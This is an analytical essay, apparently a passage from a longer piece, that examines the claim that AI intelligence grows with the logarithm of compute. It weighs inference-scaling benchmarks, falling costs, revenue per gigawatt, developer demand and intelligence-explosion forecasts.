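Ord (2025) inferred the $30,000 figure. He noted in April that the model had written about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He estimated that a person would solve a puzzle for $3, while ARC Prize estimated about $5.

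In the January essay for Forethought, Ord assumed that costs fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap takes five years to close, and his best guess was that AI would beat o3's score at human cost in less than six. A year later, *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compared the roughly $4,500 per puzzle with the cost of GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% for about $12 per puzzle. Ord's rate would have left the cost above $1,000. His forecast may well come true, but costs on this benchmark fell much faster than he assumed.

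The flatness of o3's curve helps explain why the cost fell so quickly. The early o3 already scored 75.7% for $27, so a model that did 12 points better at the same price would cut the cost of reaching 87.5% by a factor of about 170. Near the top of an S-curve, a modest improvement in the model replaces a huge amount of inference. Falls in cost there are weak evidence about tasks on the steep part of the curve.

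### The curves of 2026

The clearest logarithmic gains of 2026 come from computer security. In March, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, up to the study's limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks took between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve. An average run at the limit cost around $10. In simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI found logarithmic gains with no plateau up to 100 million tokens.

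Other subjects gave very different slopes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual. Converting their average gains to a common scale makes the benchmarks easier to compare:

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
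| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

HealthBench scores had leveled off before 16,000 tokens for every model, while TerminalBench scores were still rising for all six at 10 million. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied greatly between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with software feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points without it, so a good part of the gain again depended on having a checker.

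Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks need more compute even without diminishing returns. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A benchmark that mixes short and long tasks can therefore produce a logarithmic curve simply because a larger budget brings longer tasks within reach. The same kind of progress looks much better when measured by task length. When AISI raised the budget 20-fold, the length of security task that the best models completed 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14.

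More reasoning can even lower the total cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test on small games with unexplained rules. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7% and cut the total cost from about $38,000 to $26,000, presumably because better planning avoided wasted moves. With a different software setup that kept its reasoning from one move to the next, the model scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

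Very long runs tend to fall short of logarithmic growth. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' accuracy usually rose at first and then stalled or fell, partly because agents lost answers they had previously got right as the record of their earlier work grew. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown by comparison with independent attempts, whose benefit can be calculated exactly. If one run makes *n* independent attempts and another makes *m*, the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of them, so the first run wins with odds of *n* to *m*. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, odds of ten to one equal 400 points, so making ten times as many independent attempts adds exactly 400 points, whatever the task.

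So repeated attempts produce logarithmic gains when nothing is learned from them. Liu and colleagues gave four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems. Several agents beat the 400-point rate early on, but across all the problems together, all of them had fallen below it by the largest budgets. The best human programmers, working on contest problems for days, improved faster than logarithmically and overtook the agents. The agents did better when they started afresh after a while. On one packing puzzle, dividing the 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 points more than a single long session and 355 more than ten short ones.

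## Diminishing returns and the case for spending more

If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each further unit takes ten times the resources of the last. Toby Ord had already criticized AI scaling on these grounds in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, which appeared on 13 January 2025, nearly four weeks before Altman's essay. He noted that under the 2020 law for compute, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times more compute. Computer scientists generally call a problem intractable if steady gains need exponentially growing resources, which is typical of methods that try every possible solution. A power law grows more slowly than an exponential, but on Ord's measure of accuracy, the reciprocal of the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. Powers above 3 are rare in problems considered tractable.

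Halving the loss is a larger improvement than it sounds, because loss is a logarithm. A fall from 6 to 3 raises the typical probability of the right next token from 0.25% to 5%, a factor of 20. Training compute has also been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes ten years. Ord accepted that AI had improved impressively over time, but he thought progress per dollar was probably getting worse on most measures. He called the scaling laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling".

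### Slow progress and broken laws

In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, the essayist Gwern Branwen uses the term more narrowly, to mean results worse than the known power laws predict. By that definition, returns have not diminished as long as new models match those predictions, however much each improvement costs. This is compatible with what Ord wrote. An engineer can use Gwern's test to check whether the method still works, but an investor deciding whether to pay for the next tenfold increase needs to know what it will bring, because the investment can be bad even if the power law predicts the results accurately.

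If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, progress is steady as long as resources multiply by the same factor each year. Fourfold annual growth in compute adds 0.6 units a year on a base-10 scale, and twofold growth adds 0.3. Cutting the growth rate from fourfold to twofold would therefore halve the pace of progress. Progress would plateau only if resources stopped growing or returns fell below the logarithmic trend.

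Nathan Garland is more worried that the curve may bend. In *Can bigger-is-better ‘scaling laws’ keep AI improving forever?*, a 2025 article for The Conversation that quotes Altman's sentence, he points out that the laws come from drawing lines on charts of experimental data. Some scaling laws hold up very well, and modern aerodynamics depends on them, but Garland thinks we can't be sure from history that a given law will continue to hold. This is a fair objection to Altman's "arbitrary amounts of money", but it doesn't dispute the shape of the curve so far.

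### Falling costs

Altman's answer to the expense was that costs fall about tenfold a year. OpenAI's list prices do not support his example of a 150-fold fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. GPT-4 launched in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o launched in May 2024 at $5 and $15, and a version released that August cost $2.50 and $10. From GPT-4 to the August version, the price fell 12-fold for input and sixfold for output, or roughly 3.5- to 6-fold a year. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024, cost $0.15 and $0.60, or 1/200 and 1/100 of GPT-4's prices. Altman may have meant that model, since 150 is halfway between 100 and 200.

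GPT-4o was also better than GPT-4, so its price understates how far the cost of GPT-4-level performance had fallen. Estimates that hold performance fixed vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, used Epoch AI's data and found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's own estimate runs from 9- to 900-fold, depending on the task, with a median of about 50-fold. Altman's tenfold is at the top of the first range and near the bottom of the second. *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, on the anonymous blog "just a tourist", points out that the price per token can also mislead, because a reasoning model may write many tokens before it answers. Its example is DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which is cheap per token but used so many tokens on one set of tests that it saved less money overall than its token price suggested.

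Altman was bolder in October 2026 on the podcast Cheeky Pint, whose episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* covers OpenAI's use of large teams of AI agents in mathematics. In Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he estimates that the compute for one proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, cost roughly $10 million. He bets that OpenAI could repeat the proof a year later for a hundredth of that. But the cost of the first attempt included finding out how many agents to use and how long to run them, so a hundredfold saving on a repeat would be weak evidence of what the next new proof would cost.

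Falling AI costs also weaken the argument for spending more now. If costs fall tenfold a year, a company with a fixed budget gains one unit of intelligence every year, and one that spends ten times as much gets the same unit a year earlier. The value of the extra spending depends on how much it is worth to have that unit a year early.

Ord replies to the argument from efficiency that better algorithms change only a constant factor. Every unit of intelligence takes fewer resources, but each still takes ten times as much as the one before. This is not quite right, because some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. It might reduce the compute needed by a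 factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25 FLOP.

On those numbers, the saving grows by about 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. Ten times the compute then has the effect of 13 times as much, and adds 1.11 units of intelligence instead of 1. This makes the curve steeper, so Ord is wrong that algorithms can change only the constant. But the curve is still logarithmic, and the resources needed for progress still grow exponentially, as Ord says.

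### Small gains and long tasks

Another reply, from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025), is that small gains in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. Suppose every step of a task has the same chance of success, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. A model that gets 97% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 23-step task. At 98% the length rises to 34 steps, at 99% to 69, and at 99.9% to 693. Equal gains in accuracy therefore add more and more steps.

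The arithmetic is correct, but real agents don't follow it exactly. They can notice and correct mistakes, which lets them complete longer tasks than the formula predicts. But they can lose track of earlier work, and their accuracy on very long runs has tended to stall. A logarithmic curve also doesn't guarantee that the last percentage point of accuracy will require the same resources as the others.

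METR's measurements avoid these assumptions because they record the length of the tasks that models complete. That length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Ord cites estimates that effective compute grew about 12-fold a year over much of the same period. These figures imply that task length roughly tripled with each tenfold increase in effective compute, which is much faster than logarithmic growth but slower than proportional growth.

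### What one more unit must be worth

Altman's case for investment depends on the value of intelligence. Let each tenfold increase in resources add one unit, and let each unit multiply value by *m*. Value then grows as a power of resources:

V ∝ R^(log₁₀ m)

where *V* is value and *R* is resources. If *m* is 10, the exponent is 1 and value grows in proportion to spending. If *m* is 3, the exponent is 0.48 and ten times the spending brings three times the value. If *m* is 20, it brings twenty times the value. *Intelligence = log(Compute)* reaches the proportional case by assuming that value is exponential in intelligence, so that the exponential cancels the logarithm, and admits that this is only a "toy equation".

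An *m* below 10 doesn't mean that a company should stop at once. Suppose that an AI system costs $10 million and is worth $1 billion, and that *m* is only 2:

| Total spending | Extra cost | Total value | Extra value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | | $1 billion | |
| $100 million | $90 million | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 billion | $900 million | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | $9 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion |

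The first two increases are excellent investments even though the return per dollar falls each time, but the third loses $5 billion. Much of the past decade's scaling could have been worthwhile simply because it began when spending was tiny compared with the possible benefits. Ord similarly explains that early supporters found the scaling laws so exciting because costs could rise by a factor of thousands and still be within reach of a large company. Only an *m* of at least 10 would justify spending "arbitrary amounts".

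Altman went further and claimed, without evidence, that value is super-exponential, which would mean that *m* itself keeps rising. Ord had raised a similar possibility in January, writing that if financial returns grew faster than spending, one would expect a few companies to invest as much as they could. The industry does resemble that, but it would look the same if companies merely expected such returns.

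The best argument for a high *m* is that many uses of AI have thresholds. A coding agent that needs help every ten minutes is a convenience, but one that can work alone for several hours replaces labour. Similarly, a self-driving car is a liability until it is safe enough. Value jumps when AI crosses a threshold, but *m* could be close to 1 between thresholds, so they give no reason to expect value to rise steadily. If value were proportional to task length, METR's trend would imply an *m* of about 3 per tenfold increase in effective compute.

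### What revenue shows

OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, published three years of figures for the company's compute, given as electrical power in gigawatts, and its annualized revenue:

| Year | Compute | Revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
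| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Compute grew 9.5-fold and revenue about tenfold. If we use revenue to measure value and compute to measure resources, *m* is about 10.5, almost exactly the level at which value grows in proportion to resources. The slight rise in *m* in 2025 could be due to rounding, so these figures are no evidence of the increasing *m* that Altman's argument requires.

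They are a weak test in any case. A company with ten times the servers can serve ten times the customers, so its revenue can grow with compute even if its models never improve. Causation also runs the other way because, as Friar explains, OpenAI uses revenue to pay for more compute. Revenue also isn't profit, and SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's loss would more than double that year to $17 billion.

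Revenue has kept growing. Sacra, which tracks private companies, puts OpenAI's at $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, with an annualized rate of $40 billion in July. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures collected in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). The Financial Times linked OpenAI's summer jump to the release of GPT-5.6, which suggests that customers pay for better models as well as more capacity.

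OpenAI was less confident at the time of Altman's essay. In a 2026 podcast interview summarized by Long Yue in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman recalled that in early 2025 the company worried that revenue would not keep up with its purchases of compute, and that it started consumer and media products partly to keep its chips in use. He now finds that worry absurd, because the industry's revenue grew faster than expected. That growth supports his advice to invest, but he could hardly have had firm evidence in February 2025 that it would happen.

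### Whether customers pay for the smartest model

Data on developers show more directly what an extra unit of intelligence is worth to a buyer, and by that measure its value is falling. According to an October 2026 estimate in The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*, a 10-point rise in a model's score on an intelligence index went with 20% more traffic from developers, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. At the new rate, a tenfold increase in traffic would take about 126 points, up from about 44.

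However, EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) cautions that the figure is only a correlation, and traffic doesn't measure revenue. Tunguz's *Model release exhaustion* reports that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, go to models that are not state of the art. The six that produce most of those tokens cost 2.5% as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and perform about 77% as well. If all of the 84% were priced that low and the other 16% were priced like Fable 5, the 16% would bring in 88% of the revenue.

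Ramp, a company that issues business credit cards, found that Fable 5, the most expensive model, accounted for 8% of its customers' spending on Anthropic models in July 2026, while the cheaper Opus 4.8 accounted for 28%. But Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that most AI traffic at the hosting company Vercel runs on models less than two months old. Many customers seem to want the newest model that is good enough for the job, rather than the most intelligent one at any price.

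Putting intelligence to use has also been harder than the industry expected. In a joint episode of the podcasts No Priors and Latent Space, recorded at Microsoft's 2026 Build conference, Nadella repeated that "intelligence is log of compute kind of works", but thought the industry had underestimated how complex it is to deploy models so that they deliver value. In an August 2026 interview with David Senra, Altman admitted that after GPT-4 he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, and that he had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. He still copies and pastes from his email, although OpenAI's own agent could do it. Even if such delays only postpone the value, they can turn a sound investment into a loss, because chips depreciate within years and borrowers must pay interest in the meantime.

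Altman's third observation is about value to society, which none of this measures. By his account, OpenAI has spent several hundred million dollars of compute on mathematics, and a published proof is useful to everyone but earns the company little. When competition cuts prices, users keep most of the benefit, and revenue can fall while value rises. A company that is slightly ahead can also gain revenue by taking a rival's customers, without adding much value overall. In *Dylan Patel*, an interview with the analyst of that name, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as earning more from each unit of compute and therefore outbidding everyone else for it. That is a good reason for those two companies to spend more, but revenue per gigawatt doesn't show whether society gains in proportion.

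### The speed of AI progress

Logarithmic growth also seems to count against an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own successors faster and faster. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that even keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, considers an extreme case in which a machine's rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence after time *T* then grows like *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line.

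That case assumes more than Altman's claim does. Intelligence could be the logarithm of effective compute while effective compute grew faster and faster, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software again. Davidson describes the usual model of this process, in which *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency and progress accelerates, whereas progress fizzles out if *r* is below 1.

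Algorithms that help more at larger scale make *r* look higher than it would be in a software-only explosion, because past gains came while compute was growing, and in such an explosion it would hardly grow. Davidson thinks the error is small. In his hypothetical example, a company's 2026 algorithms appear to be about 3 times as efficient as its 2025 algorithms when it uses them to train a larger model, and 2.5 times as efficient when it uses only its 2025 compute.

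Estimates of the outcome differ widely. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Ord is more sceptical of the wildest scenarios. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time each round of the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a point.

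Naam also sees no sign of acceleration so far, but METR has since found some. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November report that METR wrote for Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously had in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration, "with substantial uncertainty", to AI help with writing code.

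On a logarithmic curve, doubling the pace of progress would require effective compute to grow 144-fold in a year instead of 12-fold. If Anthropic's training compute grew fourfold as usual, its algorithms would have had to become 36 times as efficient, far more than the tenfold yearly gains that Davidson has heard rumours of. Either its compute grew much more than fourfold, or its benchmark scores don't follow the logarithm. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't tell which. Davidson wants AI companies to publish how their newest algorithms perform with the previous year's compute, which would show how much progress would remain if the supply of chips stopped growing.
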